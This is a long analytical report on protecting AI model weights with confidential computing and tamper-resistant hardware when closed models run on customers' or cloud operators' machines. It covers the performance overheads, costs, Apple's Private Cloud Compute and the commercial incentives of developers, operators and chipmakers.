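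In May 2026, at the server maker Dell's annual conference, the companies announced a version that runs on Dell servers with NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA described it as a preview and stressed that confidential computing would avoid exposing either the model or the customer's data. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* tells customers that they can now run Gemini locally, and focuses mainly on their control over their own data. Because confidential computing can protect both, a customer may buy it to protect its data while Google requires it to protect the weights. *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros* (Fraga, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google was also preparing Gemini for Cloud Dedicated, part of its range of "sovereign" clouds in Europe.

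According to NVIDIA, SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, promised at the same Dell conference to bring its latest models to customers' Dell machines, with confidential computing protecting both the weights and the customers' data. Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres* described the deployments as "on-premise or hybrid", so some customers may not run the whole system themselves. NVIDIA now lists the partnership among its success stories but gives no date and names no one using it.

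The same list includes Deepgram, a voice AI company, which works with Fortanix to keep its model's weights and customers' audio encrypted while the model runs on premises in regulated industries. This entry also gives no date or end customer. An engineer at ElevenLabs, another voice company, says in Fortanix's sales material that the technology lets organizations in government, healthcare and finance run its models on their own servers. He is describing an offer, and perhaps installations too, but he names none. Poolside, which sells AI for programming, offers its system on Dell hardware inside customers' own networks, including air-gapped ones, and emphasizes that customers keep control of their code and data.

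Nearly all of this information comes from companies selling the models, the servers or the security. No independent source appears to have named a customer that runs a closed frontier model on its own machines and described the confidential computing that protects the weights. The deals are reasonable evidence that developers will now consider such sales, since Google and SpaceXAI would be unlikely to advertise them otherwise, but they don't show how much money the sales bring in.

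### Writing the terms down

Each of these deals needs an agreement about which machines may unlock the model. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, proposed a common format called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that "WCM protects the model from the customer." The WCM consists of a draft specification, a Python software kit and 91 public tests, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

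A manifest identifies a set of weights, lists the fingerprints of the programs that may decrypt them, and specifies what evidence the hardware must supply. The developer signs it, as does a custodian who runs the key service. When a machine requests the key, the service sends it a single-use challenge. The machine must include the challenge and a new public key in its signed evidence. An impostor who sends old evidence is rejected because it doesn't contain the current challenge. An impostor who forwards another machine's evidence receives a model key that only the other machine can decrypt.

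Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the program must also renew its authorization at set intervals. If it fails to do so, it must stop serving the model and wipe its key. A developer could therefore end the arrangement with a customer it no longer trusted, unless someone had already taken a readable copy of the model.

The public demonstration tests only the system's logic. It runs the key service and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key, and the tests skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. Siddique reported that the demonstration released the key for an approved program and refused it for a changed one. He called the 91 passes a self-test, not an independent certification. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers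 in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. A cloud company's server is an easy test for a system meant to restrain customers, because the customer can't open it.

Siddique adds that a fingerprint identifies the running program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the developer approves a program that can export the weights, the fingerprint check won't stop it from doing so. The key service also can't recognize evidence forged with a signing key extracted from a chip. OPAQUE cites published research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

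Microsoft recommends a similar scheme in *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (4 September 2026). It advises organizations to release weights, keys and data only after the hardware has supplied acceptable evidence, and to treat each release as a "renewable lease". Microsoft warns that attackers may have physical access to the machines, and that remote revocation can't be relied on when a machine is disconnected. Its only statement about countering physical attacks is "Physical controls address what measurement cannot see", and it doesn't specify the controls or who should install them. It also recommends confidential computing only within the platform's documented threat model, and NVIDIA's excludes physical attack.

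### Why isn't there an enclosure?

Running closed models on customers' own machines should create the strongest commercial case for physical tamper protection. In a cloud datacenter, a technician who wants to open a server has to get past the guards and cameras of a company with a reputation to protect. On the customer's premises, the guards work for the customer, which can spend weeks opening the server and buy another of the same type to practice on. A customer such as a bank may have no wish to steal the weights, but the developer still has to worry about every technician the bank employs. It also has to worry about government customers that have their own skilled engineers and would be hard to sue.

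The risk also grows with each sale. If a hundred customers each have an independent 0.2% annual chance of theft, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights is about 18% a year. If one customer discovered a way to attack the chip, the same method might work at all the others.

The developer knows almost nothing about what happens in a customer's building, so even a plain tamper-evident seal would be more useful there than in the developer's own datacenter. A broken seal could justify withholding the next model or help prove a breach of contract. Inspection need not cost much if the supplier already sends people to repair the machines. But the developer would learn of a theft only at the next visit, and an air-gapped machine can't send a warning sooner. A tamper-responsive enclosure therefore suits these sales much better.

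None of the products described above advertises such an enclosure around the accelerator. Their hardware protections are attestation, encryption and, in the Gemini version that Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* describes, a secure BIOS (the software that starts the machine). Many servers have a switch that records when someone lifts the lid, but the customer usually administers the server that keeps the record. Fortanix's HSM, certified to level 3 of the older standard FIPS 140-2, comes closest to tamper-responsive hardware, but it guards the key before release. Once the weights are in the accelerator's memory, their protection against physical attack depends on the chip's design and the contract's restrictions.

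Government security rules do little to protect a developer's weights from the customer either. Techzine's *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed Cloud* reports that the US government has approved the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud for Secret and Top Secret work. Such approvals concern the safety of the government's secrets, not Google's weights, and the guards at a classified site answer to the customer.

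One explanation is that confidential computing has already made the sale possible. In the bank example, it turned a contract the developer should refuse into one worth $6 million a year. If an enclosure then cuts the chance of theft from 0.2% to 0.05%, it saves the developer another $3 million a year in expected losses. That may be worth having, but it adds no revenue, so the developer must again weigh a certain cost against a theft that may never happen.

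An enclosure earns revenue only where confidential computing doesn't reduce the risk enough for the developer to accept the sale. Suppose the customer is a foreign agency with good laboratories, and the chance of theft is still 0.6% a year with confidential computing. The expected loss is $12 million, so the developer refuses a contract worth $10 million. An enclosure that cut the chance to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss to $2 million, so it would be worth up to $8 million a year. Demand for physical protection therefore depends on developers who refuse particular customers because of physical risk but would accept them with a good enclosure. Such refusals seldom become public. At the Dell conference, OpenAI announced only that Codex, its coding agent, would connect to Dell's data platform. It did not announce that its models would run on customers' servers, but there could be many reasons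 for that.

A few such developers might be enough. According to elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, NVIDIA began researching confidential computing for GPUs because one customer asked for it. A single large developer that made an enclosure a condition of sale could perhaps prompt similar work on physical protection. NVIDIA's research had started about six years before the October 2025 workshop where elsiejang1 heard this, so the developer might wait a long time.

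### Who needs a closed model at home?

A survey by Dell, which sells on-premises servers, found that 67% of AI workloads run outside the cloud and that 88% of respondents run at least one on premises. These figures are much too broad to measure demand for protected weights, because they cover AI of every kind and the 67% includes laptops, factory devices and rented space in other companies' datacenters. The relevant customers are those who need a model on their own machines (because of data rules, cost, slow connections or a wish for independence) and need a better one than they can get for free.

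Many organizations that must keep their data on premises seem to manage with free open models. Google Cloud wrote that such organizations had previously been unable to get the latest AI, and NVIDIA has made much the same point about firms limited to their own or open models. But open models have improved, and they run on the same servers as closed ones. Dell offers models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, along with Google's open Gemma 4. Buyers wary of Chinese models could also turn to Reflection, an American developer whose open models are coming to the same machines, according to Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era*. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control as the reasons organizations adopt open weights, and these are largely the reasons for buying a closed model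 on premises.

This competition limits what a developer can charge. If a free model does most of what the bank wants, the profit on the contract might be $3 million instead of $10 million. The expected loss with confidential computing is $4 million, so the developer should refuse again.

Some customers may also not need to hold the machines themselves. In September 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate copy of the system. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported Cohere's promise that neither it nor the cloud provider can see the customer's data. A bank that only wants privacy could buy this service instead of keeping the hardware itself. Confidential computing therefore reduces some customers' need for on-premises systems, even though it makes selling them safer for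 the developer.

The customers who remain may dislike the terms. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* advises governments buying such packages to expand their strategic choices without losing access to the most capable AI. A model that stops working when its foreign owner declines to renew a key is a poor fit for a government seeking independence. The developer can offer a longer lease to reassure such a buyer, but it then keeps less control over its weights.

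Distillation is a bigger problem for the developer on premises than online, because the developer sees none of the requests. A dishonest customer could train a rival model on the answers without opening the server. The developer can build a cap on the number of requests into the approved program, but honest customers with a lot of work to do will object to a tight cap.

A cheaper precaution is to send customers only smaller or older models. Dell says the model in its Google partnership is Gemini 3 Flash, and Flash is Google's label for its faster, cheaper models. A developer that takes this precaution has less to lose if a customer steals the model, so it has less reason to pay for a tamper-evident enclosure.

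## What does the protection cost in money, speed and upkeep?

Confidential computing can reduce the output of a developer's machines by 1% or by more than a third, depending mostly on the software and how much data moves between chips. Nobody appears to have published a price for a tamper-responsive enclosure around an AI accelerator, so any estimate has to start from the engineering problems.

### How much slower is a confidential GPU?

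NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that a model in confidential mode runs at "up to 98%" of its normal speed. NVIDIA tested one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, on a server with B300 chips (from Blackwell, the generation after the H100) at 14 combinations of load and question length. Throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, and only two combinations reached 98% of normal. The average loss was 3.9%, which is small but about twice the 2% that the headline figure suggests.

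Other measurements on Blackwell chips agree with NVIDIA's when engineers have tuned the software, but show far worse performance when they haven't. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on the same eight-GPU server with the protection on and off. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, made similar comparisons, mostly from single runs. Both pairs work for companies in the confidential computing business (Confidential.ai and Phala), so their unfavorable results are more believable than their favorable ones.

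Results on the older H100 also vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich with support from Intel, measured speed losses of 4 to 8% on Microsoft's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found losses of about 15% and 17% on Google's. It reports these as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the gap by the confidential speed instead of the normal one. Those higher figures are more useful to a buyer because they give the extra capacity needed to do the same work. The two studies used different models, processors and software, and the second did not trace the cause of the slowdown.

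| Measured by | Hardware | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers, tuned software | 1.5% or 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, short answers, tuned software | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, light load | 1.1% |
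| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B, standard software | 27.6% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B; Qwen3-30B | 15%; 17% |

### Where the time goes

The GPU itself calculates at almost full speed. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal speed on a B300 for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation. The delay comes from moving data into and out of the chip.

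Part of that traffic is the many small commands from the CPU to the GPU. In confidential mode, the CPU has to encrypt each command, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the software sent about 185 commands for each generation step, which adds one token to each answer. The step grew from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. The remedy is to record the commands once and have the GPU replay them as a single unit. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

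Waiting causes the largest losses in the table. Serving software normally copies the latest tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode the program has to stop until the copy finishes, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate thread and, with other patches, reduced the loss on a single GPU to around 1%. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss on another model by changing one setting so that the software no longer tried to overlap the copy with the next step.

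Bulk transfers from CPU to GPU also slowed, from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second on the B300. This hardly matters for weights that stay in the GPU's memory, but it does matter for services that save memory by moving the stored state of a conversation out to the CPU and back. In one test of this method, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and the same change of setting then removed nearly all of the difference.

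Faster chips can increase the relative performance loss, because they shorten the calculation but not the time that protection adds to data transfers. Yin and Wang found that one workload lost about 10% on a cheaper Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300. A new standard called TDISP would let a GPU exchange protected data with the CPU's TEE more directly, but it was not yet available on the systems they tested.

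When several GPUs share a model, they must also encrypt the data they exchange. Asad and Grunseid found that this slowed the links between GPUs by 10 to 18%, and small messages took about four times as long. Most of the delay occurs while the model reads the question, so it makes up a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. The slowdown for MiniMax-M2.7 was 14% with answers of 256 tokens and about 1% with answers of 2,048. Protection therefore slows a service that reads long documents and replies with a word or two much more than a chatbot that writes at length.

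### Training and jobs that span servers

In training, the GPUs exchange results at every step. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that encrypting these exchanges made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average. NVIDIA had not released the drivers they needed, so they imitated the encryption with their own software. A year later, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10 to 13% for training on eight real B200s, although a run in 8-bit arithmetic, which is meant to save time, took 24% longer. The earlier figure is therefore a poor guide to current hardware, but faster encryption may not explain the whole difference, because the models and the division of work also differed.

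All of these tests took place inside one server, but developers train leading models across many. Normally a network card reads a GPU's memory directly. Confidential mode blocked this on the B200, so data bound for another server had to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a ceiling of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. In *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads*, the European cloud company Verda describes confidential training across servers as "a hard problem that the industry is still solving" and lists it as a future product. NVIDIA's newer 72-GPU rack lets more chips work together under protection, but when a training run spans several racks, its data still has to cross the network between them.

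Protecting weights from the start of training, even from the developer's own staff, would therefore cost the most, and the developer may not be able to buy protection at that scale.

Rented machines have a smaller version of the same problem. Google Cloud offers the confidential H100 only in a single-GPU machine, according to *From clicks to clusters*, and Microsoft's confidential H100 machines also have one GPU each. With 80 and 94 gigabytes of GPU memory respectively, neither can hold a frontier model whose weights run to terabytes.

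### What cloud providers charge

Protecting Google's one-H100 machine adds about $0.98 an hour for the GPU and $0.12 an hour for the processor and memory, at the rates in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*. The price-comparison site CloudOptimo lists the machine without the protection at $8,076 a month, or about $11.06 an hour, so the protection adds roughly 10%.

Microsoft seems to charge nothing extra for a confidential machine in at least one region. CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5* lists the confidential machine at $6.98 an hour in East US 2, and CloudPrice's *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5* lists the ordinary one at the same price.

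Verda's prices for confidential computing look much higher, at $11.92 an hour for a B300 and $9.32 for a B200. In August 2026 Verda charged $7.50 and $6.11 for the ordinary versions. This suggests a premium of more than 50%, but the confidential computing prices date from November, so some of the difference may come from a general rise in Verda's prices.

A customer pays for the slowdown as well as the surcharge. Wang and colleagues used the same type of Google machine, and at the speeds they measured, a confidential token costs 29 to 33% more than an ordinary one. Chrapek and colleagues used a Microsoft machine, where the slowdown alone adds 5 to 8%. These list prices matter most to companies that rent a few GPUs. A large developer negotiates its own rates or owns its chips, so the slowdown is its main expense from the protection. The 2% slowdown assumed in the earlier $100 million example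 is close to the best results for running a model. At the 10% measured for training, the cost would be $500 million.

The protection adds little to electricity costs. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential GPUs drew no more power than ordinary ones, and sometimes less because they spent more time idle. That idle time does not reduce the GPUs' purchase price.

### Running a machine that nobody can look into

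The good results in the table took skilled work, which confidential mode makes harder. Engineers usually diagnose a slow model by timing each operation on the GPU, and confidential mode prevents this. Some serving software also times several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest, so it may choose a slower one when the timer is unreliable. In one early test, Asad and Grunseid measured a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because previous jobs had left the GPU in a bad state. They then began rebooting before every measurement.

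Yin and Wang traced almost all of one slowdown to 1,138 small copying operations, then wrote five patches aimed at those operations and the code around them, but none helped much. Changing one setting, which takes a moment, did help, and a further improvement needed about 30 lines of code. Most of the work was in finding the fix, and a developer with its own serving software may have to repeat the search.

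The standard loader took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a confidential B300. Yin and Wang rewrote the loader and cut this to 8.4 seconds. A company that starts new servers when demand rises, or restarts them after a crash, would notice the difference.

The protection also makes incident response harder. When an ordinary server malfunctions, an administrator can log in, examine its memory and save a copy. A copy of a confidential server's memory could contain the weights, so the developer has to decide beforehand what the protected program may report, and a detailed log could itself leak information. An urgent repair changes the program's fingerprint, so somebody must approve the new version before it can run the model. Requiring several people to sign prolongs the outage, but letting one engineer sign alone means a thief needs to fool only that engineer.

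The key system also needs upkeep. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests. But if the key system fails, servers that crash can't come back online. The developer can keep a backup system and spare copies of the key, but these need guarding too.

None of these studies estimates the cost of labor. Twenty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is a small sum for a developer that spends billions on computing but prohibitive for many smaller companies. Even a large developer may hesitate, because most of the people who can do this work are the ones it wants making its next model run faster.

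### Why is an accelerator harder to enclose than an HSM?

A hardware security module (HSM) handles small amounts of data, gives off modest heat and can stay shut for years. According to Petrie and Aarne, a single B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of it has to get out through the enclosure.

A manufacturer could put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, where the layer must be very thin and conduct heat very well, or enclose the cooler too. With air cooling, the enclosure wall needs holes, which the manufacturer could fill with a metal foam that lets air through but gives a probe no straight path. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or a sealed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

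Data must also get out, and an attacker can tap any connection that crosses the wall. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and other GPUs would take about 3% of the H100's computing power, and encrypting traffic to its own memory about 11%, though dedicated circuits might be more efficient. The wall should therefore go around the memory as well as the processor. In confidential mode, Blackwell chips encrypt their links to other GPUs, so a developer using that mode already bears some of this overhead.

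Breakdowns also add to upkeep. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year (an invented figure), a sealed box of eight would have a 34% chance of at least one failure, and a sealed rack of 72 a 97% chance. The builder can include spare chips and leave failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would be simpler in NVIDIA's racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes around it.

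A false alarm looks like a breakdown until somebody investigates. Sensors that detect sudden temperature changes would have to avoid triggering when a chip goes from idle to over a kilowatt in normal use. If the enclosure responds only by erasing keys and data, a false alarm interrupts a job and requires an inspection. If it destroys the chip, the owner also loses the hardware, and an H100 costs about $30,000. That is a good reason not to buy an enclosure that destroys the chip merely to protect weights.

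### A chip, a server or a rack

A chip-sized enclosure leaves an attacker the least room to work. They would probably need a focused ion beam machine, a laboratory instrument that can cut and rewire circuits. The manufacturer can add the enclosure before the chip goes to other companies, and staff can replace a failed chip without opening the enclosures around other chips. But each model of chip needs its own enclosure design.

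A server-sized enclosure has space for the coolers and could follow the standard dimensions of a server tray, but one faulty component may take the whole tray out of service. A rack-sized enclosure also encloses the cables between trays, but technicians visit racks often, and each visit creates an opportunity for unauthorized access.

The size of the enclosure also affects how many a thief would have to defeat. A two-terabyte model would need the memory of at least 11 B200s. If each chip had its own enclosure, a thief would have to defeat at least 11 to collect the weights, unless the first yielded a signing key for requesting the rest. If a single enclosure surrounded the rack, the thief would have to defeat only that one.

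### How long it would take, and how much buyers might accept

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop. Protecting every leading chip would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to build their flexHEG design into all the main accelerators. Based on Epoch AI's data, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chipmaker starts work, assuming that one agrees to. If work started at the end of 2026, the process would finish between 2030 and 2034, or later if companies buy new chips more slowly than they have been.

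This is a reasonable timetable for a treaty, which fails if many unprotected chips remain in use. A developer that wants to protect its own weights need not wait that long, because it could move its best model to the first suitable machines and leave everything else where it is. Equipment added to existing accelerators could arrive even sooner, although an attacker might detach it more easily.

Petrie and Aarne also give what they call a rough guess of the extra cost buyers would tolerate: 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required the hardware, and 20% with high-level support. The guess covers the whole flexHEG device, not only its enclosure. On a $30,000 chip, that would be $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. They propose a research program of up to $100 million. Recovering the full sum would add $1,000 to each chip if a manufacturer sold 100,000 of them, or $100 if it sold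 a million.

By the same standard, the overhead of well-tuned confidential computing is barely tolerable for running models without outside pressure, and too high for training them even under regulation. An enclosure would have to fit within whatever allowance is left. If it trapped enough heat to slow the chip by 2%, it would use up the ordinary allowance even before counting the price of the enclosure.

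## Would datacenter operators and chipmakers offer it unprompted?

Operators and chipmakers have good reason to offer confidential computing because each customer can choose whether to turn it on. They have much less reason to offer tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, because customers who don't want an enclosure can't turn it off, and the theft it prevents would mostly hurt the owner of the weights.

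### What an operator gains and gives up

A cloud company that cannot read the data on its customers' machines can sell to people who don't trust it. Gekker and colleagues report that some customers have begun to require confidential computing. AI developers have a particular reason to be wary, because some of the largest cloud companies also build their own models. A developer that works closely with such a company may reveal its know-how about running large models as well as its weights.

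The operator also gets a good defense if a model leaks. The weight owner will first suspect whoever could have copied the model, and the operator can reply that its administrators never had a readable copy. This defense is weaker for its technicians, who can open the servers. Unbroken seals would help to clear them too, but a broken seal would give the weight owner evidence for a lawsuit, so an operator that is unsure of its own staff might prefer not to install seals.

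In return, the operator can no longer see much of what happens on its own machines, so it cannot easily check whether a tenant is breaking its rules. Gekker and colleagues list the lack of monitoring tools that work under these conditions as a barrier to real deployment.

An invented example shows why an operator might offer the protection without making it standard. Suppose a cloud company earns $1 billion a year from renting out GPUs. Confidential GPUs would bring in $30 million of new business, with a profit of $9 million before paying the engineers who support them. Those engineers cost $5 million a year, which leaves $4 million, so the company should offer the protection. But if protected machines do 4% less work, customers who never asked for protection will want to pay about 4% less, so turning it on for everybody could cost $40 million a year. Asad and Grunseid write that most operators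 choose economics over confidentiality when the slowdown is severe.

The large cloud providers behave much as in this example. Google adds a surcharge for a confidential GPU, and Microsoft sells one as a separate type of machine, so neither provides the protection by default. In 2026 Google also began previewing confidential machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, which InfoQ (2026) describes as a way to get the protection without an expensive H100. Verda, a much smaller company, also prices confidential GPUs separately from ordinary ones.

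Some small firms have made confidentiality their main product. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines AI with cryptography, lists NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes among those already selling confidential inference, in which the model runs inside a TEE. It lists Microsoft's equivalent as a preview. A little-known company gains more from this technology than a famous one because customers may accept Microsoft's promise not to look at their data but have no reason to accept a start-up's.

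According to the survey, however, customers must still trust the cloud company to guard the hardware against physical attack. A start-up's guards and administrators are equally unproven. A good enclosure would therefore help small rental firms most, but they are also the least able to pay a manufacturer to design one.

A company that owns both the model and the datacenter has no outside weight owner to reassure, and protecting its weights from its own staff brings in no customers. It can win customers by reassuring its users, and Apple and Google have both built elaborate systems to do this.

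### Apple's sealed servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is probably the clearest case of a company choosing to put tamper detection around its AI servers. The service launched in 2024 to handle requests that need a larger model than an iPhone can run. The original servers used Apple's own chips instead of datacenter GPUs.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes protection that begins in the factory. Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. At the datacenter, several Apple teams check the server again against data from independent sources while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys, which are stored in a protected part of the chip, only after these checks. A user's phone will not send anything to a server without a valid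 certificate.

Tamper evidence is hard to sell partly because somebody has to act on it. Apple's customers could never inspect a server, so their phones check for the certificate that Apple issues after its own inspection. That inspection mainly covers the journey from the factory, and Apple does not explain in its description what happens if the switch trips later.

Apple's engineers also gave up tools that datacenter staff normally depend on. The servers have no remote shell (a way to log in and type commands from elsewhere), no interactive debugging and no general-purpose logging. Even during an outage, staff receive only a fixed set of measurements that Apple reviewed in advance. At every restart, a server creates new encryption keys for its data storage, so anything it saved earlier becomes unreadable.

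Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might still break into a few servers. It therefore uses what it calls target diffusion to prevent the attacker from directing a particular person's requests to those servers. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, the request carries no information identifying the user, and the phone encrypts it so that only a small group of servers can read it. Someone who controlled one server would see a small share of the traffic.

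*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, called Apple's design exceptional and the effort behind it "extremely high", beyond that of most other cloud AI services at the time. Apple was unusually well placed to make that effort. It designs the phone, the chip and the server, and sells phones partly on their privacy, so it both paid for the tamper switch and benefited from it.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's datacenters, where its most demanding requests run on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple also continues to use its own servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware involved, from which entries cannot be removed. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor's signing keys would not be enough.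 Apple retains control of the software.

At an industry conference that month, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented a four-level scale for cloud AI security. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), the top level requires defenses against side channels and hardware altered in the supply chain, and Apple considers confidential computing insufficient by itself. Yet Apple's announcement mentions no component imaging, sealed servers or tamper switches at Google's sites, though Google may use such measures without Apple advertising them. Apple did advertise records and signatures, which are easier to demand from a supplier than a new kind of hardware.

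Apple's demands changed what Google offers. The two companies developed an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the protected machines, so that outsiders can inspect it. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) promise that the advances from this work will benefit all Google Cloud customers. A single large buyer can evidently raise the standard of confidential computing for others. InfoQ notes that the companies have not disclosed the financial terms, so it is harder to say what the change cost.

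### A user's secrets and a model's weights

Like Apple's service, Google's *Private AI Compute* promises users that their data stays "isolated and private to you". Its first uses included suggestions on the Pixel 10 phone and summaries of voice recordings. According to a Google technical brief, ordinary processors run inside a TEE based on AMD's technology, while Google's AI chips (TPUs) run on a hardened platform that Google considers comparable to a TEE. The machines attest to one another before they exchange data. TechInformed reports that an outside auditor validated the initial design.

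Apple and NVIDIA are both selling privacy to users. In its 2024 description, Apple mentions protecting "model assets", but only their integrity, meaning that nobody can alter the model unnoticed. It does not promise to keep the weights secret. NVIDIA also promotes its part in the Apple service by telling users that nobody can look at their data or conversations. Apple may have little to hide from Google when it uses Google's machines, since NVIDIA says that the two companies built the models together.

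Weights still get some protection from measures meant to protect users. An administrator who cannot log in will find it harder to copy a model, and a sealed server hinders weight theft as much as it hinders spying on users.

But target diffusion does not protect weights. It works for user privacy because each server sees only a few of the requests, whereas the complete model has to sit on one server or a small group of them. An attacker who breaks into that group learns little about any chosen user but gets the whole model. A company can therefore tolerate a rare, small physical breach if its concern is users' privacy, but not if its concern is its weights, so even Apple's design falls short of what a weight owner would want.

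### Twenty sites and one model

A developer that serves the public runs copies of the same model in many buildings, and a thief needs only one of them. Suppose a model runs at 20 sites, each with an independent 0.5% chance of theft per year. The chance that at least one site loses the weights in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. If half of the sites install perfect protection, the chance is still 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. If losing the weights costs $2 billion, the expected loss falls from about $191 million a year to about $98 million.

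Even that may be too optimistic, because it assumes that thieves don't choose between sites. A thief who studies all 20 and picks the easiest will go to one of the ten without protection. If he is as likely to succeed there as anywhere, protecting the other ten has achieved nothing.

The value of protecting one site also depends on whether the others are protected. If the other 19 sites are unprotected, perfect protection at the twentieth lowers the overall chance of theft from 9.54% to 9.08%, which is worth about $9 million a year. If the other 19 are already safe, it is worth $10 million. These values are close because the risk at each site is small. If a capable state were after the model and had a 10% chance of success at each unprotected site, protecting the last site would be worth $200 million, but protecting the first would be worth only $27 million because the model would probably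 be stolen from one of the other 19 anyway.

An operator in this example has less reason to be careful when the others are careless, and the effect is strongest when the attackers are most dangerous. This differs from ordinary free riding, in which people take fewer precautions because others are careful. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (Hastings, 2020) describes such free riding among users who switch off security features and benefit from other people's precautions.

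These sums are also the developer's, not the operator's. If a theft at its site would cost an operator $50 million in lost business, preventing a 0.5% annual risk of theft is worth $250,000 a year to the operator, compared with about $9 million to the developer. The operator may expect to lose even less, since a stolen file doesn't normally reveal which site it came from. A broken seal could reveal the site, which gives the operator another reason not to fit seals.

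The developer can deal with much of this by contract. It can require the same protection at every site, make the operator pay for a loss, or keep its best model in a few buildings. This is manageable if the developer rents from three clouds, but much harder if its model runs on the premises of a hundred customers.

### Why did NVIDIA build one kind of protection and not the other?

NVIDIA's work on confidential computing reportedly began with one customer's request, but the resulting feature has many possible buyers. It can protect a developer's weights from a cloud company, a hospital's records from a developer, and an iPhone user's questions from everyone else. NVIDIA designs it once for each generation of chips, and buyers who leave it off lose no speed.

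An enclosure has fewer potential buyers, and its costs are harder to limit to those buyers. If an enclosure built into every chip slowed a $30,000 accelerator by 2%, and buyers paid in proportion to speed, the chipmaker would lose $600 per chip. The loss would be $2.4 billion on four million chips, roughly the number of datacenter GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023 by one estimate. The chipmaker could avoid most of this loss by selling a separate enclosed version, but then a small number of buyers would have to cover the full design cost.

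*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million, rising above $700 million for newer manufacturing processes. Major changes usually take two to three years to get from concept through validation. If a security feature isn't ready in time, the chipmaker must either delay the chip or save the feature for a later one. A chipmaker with impatient customers will probably delay the feature.

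People who work on hardware security describe the same pressure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance with AI rules, drew on 18 expert interviews. One hardware security expert said it is "very difficult" to convince hardware companies that security may require sacrificing performance. Academics in the field said these companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products before sale. Several experts wanted chips to have a separate region used only for security, because it is simpler to defend, but NVIDIA's GPUs handle security on a processor that also has other functions.

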